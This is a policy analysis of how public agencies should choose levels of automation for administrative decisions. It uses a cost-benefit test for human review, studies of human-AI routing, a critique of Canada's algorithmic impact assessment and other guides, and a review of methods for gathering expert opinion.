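The *vulnerability* of claimants affects both how often errors happen and how much damage they do. Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, argue that strong automation is less suitable for socially vulnerable groups, because people who do not fit standard categories can face exclusion and extra burdens. They add that digital services that seem simple often still depend on staff to help people use them. An average error rate would hide these problems, so an agency should compare errors, abandoned applications and successful appeals across groups, for instance by disability or first language.

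Automation can help vulnerable people, as when Austria's family allowance reaches parents who would never have completed a form. Vulnerability is therefore a reason to automate grants where the data allow it, and to have officials handle refusals and demands for repayment.

The *ability to explain and appeal* a decision matters beyond what the law requires, because appeals are one way an agency learns about its errors. Automation can make appeals harder even when the rules are simple. Putri and Syahrina recount that in the UK's Universal Credit and in automated Swedish social assistance, employers, landlords and tax authorities supply data that affect the outcome but don't see themselves as decision-makers. This makes responsibility harder to trace, so a tenant whose award falls because her employer reported a wage in the wrong month may not know whom to ask.

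An agency can test its decision letters by asking outside readers to identify the fact and the rule that settled each case. It should also record how long appeals take and whether they reach someone with the power to change the outcome. Letters that fail the test, or appeals that take months, count against full automation.

### How discretion has changed by sector

Putri and Syahrina also reviewed 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025 on what happened to officials' discretion after automation. They coded five sectors.

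| Sector | Studies | Typical arrangement | What happened to discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare and public health | 13 | Software suggests, an official decides | Reduced, and often confined to exceptional cases |
| Employment services | 4 | Software acts unless an official intervenes | Reduced most strongly |
| Permits, licences and similar administration | 2 | Software suggests, an official decides | Partly supported, partly reduced |
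| Policing and security | 1 | Software supplies information | Largely unchanged |
| Courts | 1 | Software suggests, a judge decides | Partly supported, partly reduced |

They explain the pattern mainly by how standardised the decisions already were. Employment services sort job seekers into categories, which suits software. In Poland, staff overrode the resulting profile in fewer than 4 percent of cases. Portugal was an exception because counsellors there kept most of their discretion, but its system was immature and used data from 2009 and 2010.

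Standardisation can't be the whole explanation, because permits and licences are also highly rule-bound, yet officials still make the final decision. Putri and Syahrina attribute the officials' role to stronger demands for accountability. That is plausible, but two explanations could be made to fit almost any pattern across only five sectors. The evidence for policing and courts comes from one study each. The court study is also an odd example of software supporting judgement, since paralegals correctly identified the judges' decisions 67 percent of the time without the system and 48 percent with it.

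The more serious limitation for choosing a level is that the review describes what agencies did, not what they should have done. Poland's system used criteria that were not in the legislation, so the fact that it was highly automated does not show that it should have been. Sectors are also too broad to have a single right level. Social welfare, for example, includes both paying a family allowance from a birth record and deciding whether a child is safe at home. An agency should apply the criteria for choosing a level to each kind of decision, and sometimes to each possible outcome.

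### When review is worth its cost

The criteria often conflict, and an agency needs some way to weigh them. Canada's federal impact assessment turns answers to a questionnaire into a score. Where an agency can estimate error rates and costs, it can do a simple calculation instead. An official should review a case when

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × cost of an error > cost of the review.

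Suppose the housing software gets 2 percent of outcomes wrong, review reduces this to 1.5 percent, and each review costs £12 of an official's time. The figures in this example are invented, and the error rates are the same for refusals and grants. A wrongful refusal costs £8,000, counting rent arrears, the risk of eviction and the work of correcting the error. A wrongful grant costs £800.

| Software's proposed outcome | Fall in error rate | Cost of an error | Saving per review | Cost per review | Result |
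|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 percentage points | £8,000 | £40 | £12 | Review |
| Grant | 0.5 percentage points | £800 | £4 | £12 | Automate |

The office should therefore send refusals to an official and let software issue grants. The break-even point is an error cost of £2,400, so the estimates of £8,000 and £800 could both be quite inaccurate without changing this recommendation.

The result is much more sensitive to how many errors the officials catch. If review reduced the error rate only to 1.9 percent, it would save £8 per refusal and no longer cover its cost. An agency has to measure the reduction in errors, because officials may correct fewer than it expects. It should measure the net reduction, since reviewers can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones.

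Most of the eight criteria affect one of the terms. Discretion and data quality affect the error rates. Severity, reversibility, vulnerability and the time it takes someone to notice an error affect how much harm the error does. Volume doesn't change the sum, so it matters only for fixed costs such as building the software.

It also matters whose losses the agency counts. A wrongful refusal saves the agency money and a wrongful grant costs it money, so an agency that looked only at its budget could end up reviewing the grants and automating the refusals. The £12 cost of a review isn't fixed either. When officials have a backlog, an hour on one file delays another, which raises the true cost.

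### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

The calculation so far treats every refusal alike, although a system's confidence usually varies from case to case. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system with a *reject option*, which lets it decline to answer. The more cases the system rejects, the fewer errors it makes on the rest. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version that minimises the expected loss from wrong answers and rejections together. The system declines when the expected loss from its best answer is higher than the loss from declining.

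Officials don't catch every error, so the housing office has to adapt the rule. In the invented example, review removes a quarter of the errors. If that share is the same however uncertain the case is, reviewing a refusal is worth the £12 once the software's chance of being wrong exceeds 0.6 percent. For a grant, the threshold is 6 percent. Most refusals would probably still go to an official, but so would the few grants the software is least certain about, which the average error rate of 2 percent had hidden.

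Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of routing. They paid American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true, meaning that about 70 percent of the statements it rated at 70 percent were true. In a first stage, the researchers showed these probabilities to 1,501 people and compared their accuracy at each value with the accuracy of simply following the model. Where the model gave 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time, while following the model would have been right about half the time. Where it gave a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people did worse than if they had followed it.

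The best design therefore automated the confident cases and sent the rest to people. A second experiment compared it with alternatives.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide every case, without the model's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the probability | 72.3% |
| The model decides every case | 73.3% |
| The model decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the probability | 74.7% |
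| The model decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases produced nearly all of the gain. Showing people the probability on the uncertain cases added 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A housing office might therefore gain more from deciding which claims officials see than from designing a better advice screen. However, the participants were members of the public, and the experiment counted both kinds of error equally. They mainly put too much trust in their own information, whereas radiologists in an earlier study discussed by Agarwal and colleagues gave too little weight to the AI's advice. The office would have to repeat the first stage with its own officials and claims.

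Routing by confidence can also fail. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a case, *ambiguity* and *novelty*. An ambiguous claim could go either way. A novel claim, such as one from a tenant who rents a houseboat, is unlike anything in the software's past data, and the software may be confident but wrong about it. The office therefore needs a separate check for unusual claims.

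*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that any fixed rule for combining calibrated predictions from several agents, human or machine, does worse than the least accurate agent in some situations, unless the rule in effect always follows the same agent. This holds even when a prediction is very confident. Collaboration can succeed when there is further structure, for example if one agent steps in only to correct obvious errors. Agarwal and colleagues supplied the missing information by measuring how accurate people were at each level of the model's confidence. An agency that picks a threshold because it sounds cautious lacks this evidence that the collaboration will work.

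### What the sum omits

Some considerations can't sensibly be given a value in a cost-benefit calculation. A tenant may have a right to be heard even if hearings hardly ever change the result, and an agency that valued hearings only by the errors they correct would abolish them. Rights therefore work better as limits that an agency applies before it makes that calculation. Dignity is harder to define, but people can reasonably object to being told they will lose their home when nobody has considered their circumstances, even if the decision is correct.

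The sum is also the same for a hundred unrelated mistakes as for one mistake repeated a hundred times. Suppose the office handles 40,000 claims a year and 2 percent go wrong, which makes 800 errors. If the errors have unrelated causes, they arrive gradually and the appeals staff can deal with them. Suppose instead that one line of code misreads every household with a lodger, and 800 tenants lose their benefit on the same morning. The expected cost is unchanged, but appeals pile up, corrections take longer, and some tenants who would have got their money back in time lose their homes. The fault may also last for years if the letters it produces look plausible.

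A shared fault is at least easier to correct than officials' scattered mistakes, which the office would have to find one at a time. Once somebody finds the fault, the office can correct the code and rerun every affected claim. Reviewing each case is a poor defence against shared faults, because a single file may look normal. The office would do better to release changes to a small group first, watch for sudden shifts in the refusal rate, and make sure it can stop the system and reverse its decisions.

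### What current AI ability changes

For a long time, agencies could rule out automating many decisions because software could not do the job. It could not read a letter about a divorce, let alone judge whether the letter described hardship. That reason is much weaker now, and studies of older models can make it look stronger than it is. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency to track families' progress through caseworkers' notes. The language model helped to show whether a family was meeting the goals in its plan, but it missed developments that took social-work judgement to recognise. Because the notes were highly sensitive, the researchers used Llama 3.1, which they could run locally. Their findings are good evidence about that model, but it is now well behind the best,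 so they are weak evidence about what current models would miss.

The balance can shift quickly. For an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues gave their fact-checking task to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with access to the web. It got 86.4 percent of statements right, against 73.3 percent for GPT-4o. They also examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that small sample is typical, the model's true error rate is between 5 and 6 percent.

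They then recalculated the best division of work, assuming people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. The share of cases sent to people falls from 45.5 percent to 13.9 percent, and the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. Having people make every decision with the model's help would now give 83.0 percent, worse than letting the model decide alone. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the model alone had been only one point ahead.

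A housing office can't assume these figures hold for its own claims, or rely on general test scores instead. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents. They looked for tests that use realistic public-sector tasks, link them into whole processes, and report cost and fairness as well as success. None met all the criteria. An agency still has to measure the error rate on its own cases.

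Most of the other criteria still apply as models improve. A better model does not make an eviction reversible or ensure that a tenant knows she could have asked for a waiver. An agent can fill some gaps in the data, such as a missing lease, but its choices about what to record still need limits. Fluent reasons may make a wrong decision harder to notice. Even with a lower error rate, a single fault can affect thousands of people, particularly if many offices use the same model.

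More capable software does change the result of this calculation. If the housing software wrongly refused only 0.2 percent of claims and review still removed a quarter of the errors, each review would save £4 and cost £12. On accuracy alone, the office should then automate refusals too. It could still have an official review them, but it would have to justify the £12 as paying for a hearing or for protection against an undiscovered fault.

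## What do existing guides contain, and what should they contain?

An agency seldom knows its error rates before it builds a system, so it usually can't start by calculating whether an official's review is worth the cost. Guides offer questionnaires, checklists and scores instead. Some help the agency choose a level of automation. Others add safeguards to a level already chosen, which is useful but doesn't help the agency choose one.

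The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, sets out what a federal department must do when software makes or supports an administrative decision. Many of these duties depend on an *impact assessment*, a questionnaire that a department completes before deployment to rate the system's possible harm. Anyone can check how the rating is calculated. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government last amended the Directive in June 2025 and updated the questionnaire to match.

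The questionnaire assigns each system one of four *impact levels*, which measure how much harm the system could do, not how automated it is. The Directive limits automation at the higher impact levels.

### What Canada's Directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists five conditions for the directive to apply to a system. One of about 97 federal institutions must use the system. The institution must have developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020, or significantly modified it since then. The system must play a part in an administrative decision, and it must replace or assist human judgement. It must also be in real use, which includes a pilot whose outputs affect some clients.

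The Directive covers decision support as well as full automation, including systems that only summarise a file for an officer or estimate the chance of fraud. A department therefore can't avoid it by having an official sign each decision, as agencies sometimes hope to do under the GDPR.

The fourth condition excludes software that automates a calculation or applies a straightforward legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. If a Canadian department ran the invented housing benefit, the Directive would probably not cover its rent formula, but it would cover software that decided the hardship waiver. This exclusion saves a lot of paperwork on simple systems. However, a mistake in the rent formula could affect every tenant, and the department would not have been required to assess the formula.

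### From answers to an impact level

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer is worth points according to how much risk it adds or reduces. The risk points add up to a *raw impact score* of up to 169, and the mitigation points add up to a separate score of up to 77.

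Suppose the housing department wants software alone to decide the hardship waiver. The table shows the real numbers of questions and maximum points, but the department's points are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Housing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System: capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 | 8 |
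| Algorithm: explainability, learning during use | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Decision: type of decision and line of business | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact: rights, health, income, reversibility, duration | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data: personal information, security, quality | 16 | 55 | 34 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 98 |

If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, the department deducts 15 percent from the raw score. Otherwise, it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: up to 25 percent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and 76 or more is Level IV.

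The housing department has earned 61 of 77 mitigation points, or 79.2 percent, so it gets no deduction. Its score stays at 98, or 58.0 percent, and the software is at Level III. At that level an official has to make the final decision, so the department can't have the full automation it wanted.

The department then adds a plan for documenting feedback from tenants' groups and earns one more mitigation point, for a total of 62, or 80.5 percent. The deduction of 14.7 points lowers the score to 83.3, or 49.3 percent. The software drops to Level II, where it may refuse the waiver without an official's involvement, even though the tenant, the decision and the software's accuracy have not changed.

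This can happen to any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99. The first 61 mitigation points have no effect, the 62nd reduces the raw score by 15 percent, and the last 15 have no further effect. A department therefore has a strong incentive to find one more point if it is just below the threshold, but hardly any reason to try if it is well below. A deduction that grew gradually would remove the jump, though any scheme with four bands will have some systems close to a boundary.

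Missing information can also change a system's level. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. If the housing team had not found out three facts, such as how long a wrongful refusal affects a tenant, and each was worth five points, its raw score would be 83, or 49.1 percent. The system would be at Level II without any mitigation, and the team would face less strict rules than if it had done the research.

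A smaller problem is that the published bands, "26% to 50%" and "51% to 75%", do not cover scores of 85 and 86, which come to 50.3 and 50.9 percent. Rounding would put 85 in Level II and 86 in Level III, but the instructions should state the rule when an official's role depends on it.

### What each impact level requires

The table lists the four sets of duties that matter most here. The row on peer review follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). That document is the consultation draft for the June 2025 amendment, so the adopted wording may differ in detail.

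| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone; people check quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Explanation | A general account of the system, published online | Also an individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
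| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The April 2023 version also put the limit on full automation between Levels II and III, so this part of the Directive has been stable. It required no special approval at Levels I and II. It required less of the human at the higher levels. There had to be "specific human intervention points" and a human had to make the final decision, but the human-involvement rule did not mention reviewing the output for accuracy and appropriateness. The draft's wording is better because an official who signs without assessing the case would satisfy the older text more easily.

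The Directive sets only a maximum level of automation. It rules out full automation at Levels III and IV. It permits full automation at Levels I and II, but doesn't help a department decide whether software should issue the decision, propose it or only gather the facts. No score leads to a recommendation to leave the decision entirely to officials. The Treasury Board could refuse to approve a Level IV system, but by then the department will have spent a lot of money on it.

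Peer review provides some protection against bad scoring. Reviewers first check the department's answers against the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the reviewers, who are the people most likely to notice the error.

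The duties at the lowest level can be light. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model used to manage employment insurance workload, completed under an older version of the tool, give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Those scores put the model at Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice to claimants. The rating may well be right, but outsiders have to judge that from the department's own published answers. A department completes the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes live, and must publish the final version.

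### Why adding up points can mislead

The points for different kinds of risk are interchangeable in this scheme. A decision that does the greatest possible harm could score the maximum of 60 points for impact and decision type and zero in every other area. Its total would be 35.5 percent, which is Level II, so software could decide alone. A system with no points for impact or decision type but the maximum everywhere else would score 109 points, or 64.5 percent, which is Level III, so an official would have to decide.

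Real systems will not be this extreme, since decisions that do serious harm usually involve personal data and vulnerable people. The example still shows a conflict within the Directive. Its descriptions associate Level IV with irreversible effects, but the questionnaire can place an irreversible decision two levels lower if the data raise few concerns. The questionnaire gives slightly more weight to data (55 points) than to impact (52 points).

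The weights in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* have changed. A superseded version had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points, and it gave no points for questions about the system itself, which are now worth up to 17. The 80 percent threshold, the 15 percent deduction and the four bands stayed the same. The officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Revising it is sensible, but percentages from two versions are not strictly comparable, and a system could change level because the government revised the questionnaire.

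### Guides built differently

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, publishes a better practice guide on automated decision-making, revised in 2025. Agencies that follow it consider early whether a decision is suitable for automation, and discretion is a main reason for caution. The guide therefore helps agencies select a level, but through legal and practical judgement rather than a score. This avoids the odd jumps in Canada's system, but two careful officials could disagree about the same benefit, and no rule would settle it.

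The UK government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making*, first published in 2021, mostly recommends safeguards. Its seven points include testing for unintended outcomes, making clear who is responsible, and complying with the law. It covers both solely automated decisions and decisions that software assists, and it advises against treating algorithms as the usual answer to the hardest problems. This warning is reasonable, but a housing office would have trouble using it to decide whether software should only draft a refusal or issue it automatically.

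AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society organisation that studies automated decisions, revised its checklists for public authorities in December 2025. In the 2021 original, an authority's answers to the first checklist determined which questions it had to answer in a transparency report. The report is a public account of the system, so these checklists also add safeguards to a level of automation the authority has already chosen. AlgorithmWatch CH, its Swiss branch, treats an impact assessment as one step among several. It also recommends publishing the assessment's results in a public register and giving the people affected an explanation and a way to defend themselves.

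*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) is the guide that most directly selects a level of automation. It sets out a scored protocol from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. The protocol considers one job role at a time and tests it at five gates in order. The first gate the role fails determines the outcome.

| Gate | What the role must show | Outcome if it fails |
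|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Automation brings a net benefit of at least 15% | Preserve: the human role stays |
| 2. Tacit knowledge | Risk of losing unwritten expertise below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience | Risk of being unable to cope with failures below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 4. Regulation | Exposure to present or future oversight rules below 0.70 | Hybrid: software acts, a human supervises |
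| 5. Trust | Risk to relationships and legitimacy below 0.70 | Augment: software assists, a human decides |

A role gets the outcome "automate" only if it passes all five gates and its weighted average on the four risks is below 0.60. A role that scores 0.65 on each risk would pass every gate but exceed that average, so its outcome would be "hybrid".

The second gate shows how the scoring works. The risk of losing tacit knowledge is

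0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality,

where each term runs from 0 to 1. The housing formula is fully codifiable, so its first term is zero and its score can't exceed 0.60. It always passes. For the hardship waiver, invented values of 0.1 for codifiability, 0.7 for irreversibility and 0.8 for criticality give 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.81. The waiver stays with an official. The protocol has split one benefit into two parts and treated them differently, which Canada's questionnaire would do only if the department filled it in twice.

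Gates also prevent a good result on one risk from cancelling a bad result on another. But assessment stops at the first gate a role fails, so a later gate that would require more caution may never be applied. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues give the examples of a UK loan-approval role that scores 0.85 on regulation and so becomes hybrid, and a branch adviser who scores 0.90 on trust, which leads to augment. A role with both problems would fail at gate 4, on regulation, and never reach gate 5, on trust. It would become hybrid, with software acting, although the trust risk alone would have required a human to decide.

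The protocol would need other changes before a government could use it. It treats the law as a score at gate 4, after the business case, and the remedy for a failing score is human supervision. But a "hybrid" refusal of housing benefit may still be solely automated under the GDPR if nobody assesses the individual case before the decision takes effect. Harm to the customer counts mainly through the bank's exposure to regulators and its loss of trust, whereas a public body should count harm to the tenant directly.

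The weights came from consensus among the bank's experts in early 2026, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe them as an expert configuration that other industries should adapt. In three of four representative cases, the result at the gates stayed the same when they raised the threshold by at least 14 percent. This suggests that the results are stable, but a protocol can give the same wrong answer at several thresholds.

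| Guide | What an agency gets from it | Effect on the level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive | An impact level with duties attached | Sets a ceiling |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide | A judgement about suitability and a list of good practices | Helps to select a level, without a score |
| UK framework | Seven areas to attend to | Adds safeguards |
| AlgorithmWatch's checklists | A transparency report | Adds safeguards |
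| Rodríguez Arias and colleagues | One of four outcomes for a role | Selects a level |

### What guidance should contain

None of these guides does the whole job, but their gaps suggest what a complete one would need.

A guide should begin by stating its scope, which should include every system that can change the outcome of an administrative decision, even a simple calculator. Agencies can complete a shorter form for simple systems. Each assessment should cover one kind of decision, such as refusing a waiver, rather than a whole programme.

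The *definitions of levels* should state who decides and who can stop the decision before it takes effect. The terms "hybrid" and "human intervention point" are too vague, because each could describe an official who examines every claim or one who looks at a monthly chart.

*Legal exclusions* come next, before any scoring. Canada rightly requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage. But its questionnaire also includes the need for new legal authority in the project's risk score, where low scores in other areas can offset it.

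The remaining criteria should be *measurable*. In the Canadian draft, Level II effects are "likely reversible" and Level III effects are "difficult to reverse". Two officials could easily assign the same eviction risk to different levels. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Directive, told Canadian parliamentarians that people implementing it had looked for the bar they needed to meet, but nobody had developed one, according to the record on openparliament.ca. For the housing office, the bar could be based on the share of wrongful refusals that it corrects before the next rent payment is due. If the office does not know this figure, the guide should require it to assume a bad one until it finds out. This requirement would reverse Canada's rule on unknown answers and give agencies a reason to collect the data.

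Criteria will still conflict, so the guide needs a *rule for conflicts*. A good rule would treat legal duties, the right to a hearing and a low limit on catastrophic harm as fixed constraints, and decide everything else by whether review is worth its cost. The simplest rule, always following the most cautious answer, would fix the problem with the order of the bank's gates, but it goes too far as a general rule because adding an official can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

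Every guide should include the option not to automate. The bank's protocol calls this "Preserve", and it is the protocol's most useful idea, because people using a form that lists only kinds of automation will always end up choosing one of them. Agencies also need a "not yet" option. The housing office, for example, might first have to clean up its address register or ask the legislature to define hardship.

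Canada's Directive is strongest on *duties attached to each level*. Its duties increase with possible harm, and a named person has to approve the system. Duties should also vary with the level of automation. When an official decides, the agency should have to give them enough time and information to disagree with the software. When software decides alone, the agency should have to run random audits, release changes in stages and show that it can reverse a batch of decisions.

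The *triggers for review* should include results, such as a rise in successful appeals, as well as changes to the system or its use. Under Canada's scope guide, a department must reassess a system after upgrading its analysis, applying it to a different population or using it for another service. Security patches and minor retraining don't require reassessment. This distinction works well for software the department controls, but it is harder to apply when a supplier replaces the language model behind a product, because the department may not know whether the change is minor until it has tested the new model on its own cases.

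A date can also trigger a reassessment. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues project each risk score forward. A role that scores 0.62 on regulation today would reach 0.77 after three years if the score rose by 0.05 a year. That exceeds the threshold of 0.70, so the role gets conditional approval and a compulsory reassessment in the third year. The yearly rise is an assumption, but the reassessment would be worthwhile even if that assumption were wrong.

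Finally, each recommendation should come with a *statement of the evidence* behind it, including how old the evidence is and whether it comes from a statute, an experiment, an agency's records or a meeting of experts. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies rest on an assumption that nobody has examined. Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV is one such policy, and a short note on what officials' review achieves would let departments judge how much protection to expect from it. The 80 percent threshold and the 15 percent deduction also need a note, because the tool's published basis is best practice and consultation, which may justify the list of questions but can hardly explain those two numbers.

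### Do fixed rules suit varied agencies?

Agencies can object that a guide this specific would fit hardly any of them. Canada's questionnaire gives the same points for the same answer whether a department is issuing permits or deciding who may enter the country, yet an error rate that is tolerable for permits might be unacceptable for entry decisions. In a checklist on human intervention, the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), also recommends tailoring oversight to its context and making it proportionate to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk is high.

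The objection is right about numbers, because no central office can know how much harm a wrongful refusal does in every programme. The bank's researchers were therefore sensible to leave their weights open to change. The objection is much weaker against the rest of the guide. A permit office and a housing office can use the same definitions of levels, legal questions and rule for conflicts, and then put in their own error rates and estimates of harm.

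Open-ended guidance also lets an agency justify a choice it has already made, a risk that supporters of such guidance tend to overlook. If an agency has signed a contract for full automation and may decide for itself what is proportionate, it will probably find full automation proportionate. Adjustable weights allow the same thing less visibly. An agency should therefore set its thresholds, with reasons, before it scores any system, and publish both.

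Some cases will still not fit the guidance. For these, it can set a default level of automation and require a written reason for any departure, which is how the rule against fettering discretion makes officials handle any policy. In Canada, a department that can't meet a requirement already has to identify it, explain why, and get two senior officials' approval before applying to a central review board for an exception. The written reasons would also help improve the guide, since if ten agencies depart from the same rule for the same reason, the rule is probably wrong.

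## How are recommendations drawn from experts, and how reliable are they?

Most guides to choosing a level of automation, including Santander's protocol and Canada's questionnaire, rest at least partly on expert opinion. The experts may well be right, but an agency's trust in them should depend on who they were, how they were questioned, and whether the question was one that experts could answer.

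Many recommendations combine factual estimates with value judgments. If the housing office asks experts how many wrongful refusals an official would catch, that question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet. How many wrongful refusals the office should tolerate is a matter of values, and years of experience with software don't settle it.

### Five ways of asking

Most studies start with *interviews*. A researcher asks open questions, transcribes the answers and sorts them into themes. Interviews are good for finding things that nobody would have put on a questionnaire. For *Techno-Optimism and Its Impact on Repetitive Civil Servant Decision Making* (2024), de Vries interviewed a Dutch official who assigned applications for home support to colleagues by hand. The official had noticed a burst of requests for help with household chores after a health fair, but only because the same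 person saw every application. One interview can show that such an effect exists, but not how common it is.

In a *workshop*, experts discuss the question together. They can clear up misunderstandings and work out a compromise, but a senior or confident person can sway everyone else.

A *Delphi panel* is designed to avoid that. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, often over three rounds. They can see what the majority thinks but not which opinion belongs to the head of department. The final answers measure how much the experts agree.

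The *RAND/UCLA appropriateness method* comes from medicine, where panels use it to judge which patients should have a particular operation. Typically, nine doctors read a review of the evidence and then privately rate a long list of specific kinds of patient, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They then meet, discuss the cases on which they differed, and rate the list again, without being pressed to agree. A median of 7 to 9 makes the operation appropriate for that kind of patient, and a median of 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate, unless the panel is split. One common definition of a split is at least three ratings between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9.

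An agency could have a panel rate kinds of housing claim in this way. For example, nine people might rate letting software alone refuse the hardship waiver to a tenant who mentions a disabled child. Ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 9 and 9 have a median of 5, and so do ratings of 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. The verdict is "uncertain" in both cases, but the first panel is sharply divided while the second mostly agrees on a middling rating. An average would hide this difference. The method shows an agency in detail what experts think about particular cases, but it doesn't test whether they are right.

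*Cooke's method*, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, tests the experts. For each quantity, an expert gives a median estimate, a low figure that the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Some of the questions are *seed questions*, to which only the organiser knows the answers. For example, the housing office might ask how many of 500 refusals that its auditors re-examined last year turned out to be wrong.

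If an expert judges uncertainty well, about one true answer in ten will fall outside the range between their low and high figures. The organiser calculates how probable the expert's results would be if the expert judged uncertainty well, and multiplies this probability by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are. The product is the expert's weight in the combined answer. With 20 seed questions, an expert whose ranges miss the truth twice does very well. An expert whose ranges miss it 12 times, six on each side, gets practically no weight, however senior, because someone who judged uncertainty well would get that result less than once in 100,000 attempts.

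Cooke's method suits questions like how many errors an official would catch, provided that the seed questions resemble the real one. It can't help with how many errors to tolerate, because organisers have no questions of that kind with known answers on which to test the experts.

### Who gets asked

Researchers often find experts through people they already know. For *Automated decision-making and good administration* (2023), Roehl began with acquaintances in Danish government and asked them to name others. (Roehl also publishes as Røhl and devised the six types of automation.) This led to 43 interviews between July 2018 and April 2019, with 11 policymakers, 17 mid-level managers and 15 senior consultants. Roehl asked which rules, norms and other topics they associated with automated decisions and good administration. The answers covered 73 topics, which Roehl grouped into 29 themes and then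 into six values: carefulness, respect for individual rights, professionalism, trustworthiness, responsiveness and empowerment.

The interviewees saw automation as both a help and a threat to most of these values. For example, it can treat like cases alike, but it can also repeat errors in its data. One policymaker recalled that officials had based the automated calculation of a "job reward" on a national income register, even though they knew the register was not always correct. Roehl concludes that the risks tend to arise on their own, while managers have to work for the benefits. This conclusion is useful to an agency that has already chosen a level of automation, but less useful for choosing one, because the interviewees did not distinguish strongly between partial and full automation.

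Staff who deal with claimants made sharper distinctions. *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making* (Huynh, 2025) draws on ten interviews in Estonia and two in Denmark. Staff who handled benefits, which depend largely on criteria such as income and residence, were open to more automation if the data were good and people kept oversight. Staff who arranged social services thought the present, limited use of software was about right. They feared losing contact with clients and doubted that software could interpret complicated lives or non-verbal cues. The contrast fits the view that the discretion a decision requires should weigh heavily in choosing its level of automation.

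It also comes from only ten public servants, who agreed to take part after Huynh sent more than 900 emails. Those who replied may have unusually strong views on automation, for or against.

De Vries reports the same problem in a thesis on *case routing*, in which software picks the employee who will handle an application under the Dutch Social Support Act but doesn't decide the application. De Vries interviewed 12 experts from 11 municipalities and acknowledges that those who agreed to talk were already keen to think about AI. Many of the others who ran the service knew little about AI, so much of the evidence on introducing it came from a handful of people. When de Vries offered examples to clarify a question, some interviewees simply agreed with them.

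De Vries had also chosen AI routing as the solution before considering alternatives, and one outside supervisor came from Councyl, the company behind the routing tool. The Hague, the site of the case study, then decided not to adopt the tool, partly because it had already invested in routing by hand. De Vries concluded that the research had been too optimistic about technology from the start. Because the case study ended early, nobody could compare the experts' advice with what happened in practice.

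A group is less likely to notice an assumption that all its members share. Farinha, Pereira and Almeida (2024), in *A framework to support Robotic process automation*, asked 34 specialists how organisations should pick processes for this kind of automation, in which software works through the same screens as a clerk. Half the panel developed such software and half analysed processes for it. Their final list has 32 criteria, including feasibility, savings, data security and the number of exceptions. None covers how a mistake would affect the person whose case it is. The panel may have cared a great deal about that, but it was not part of the job they were thinking about.

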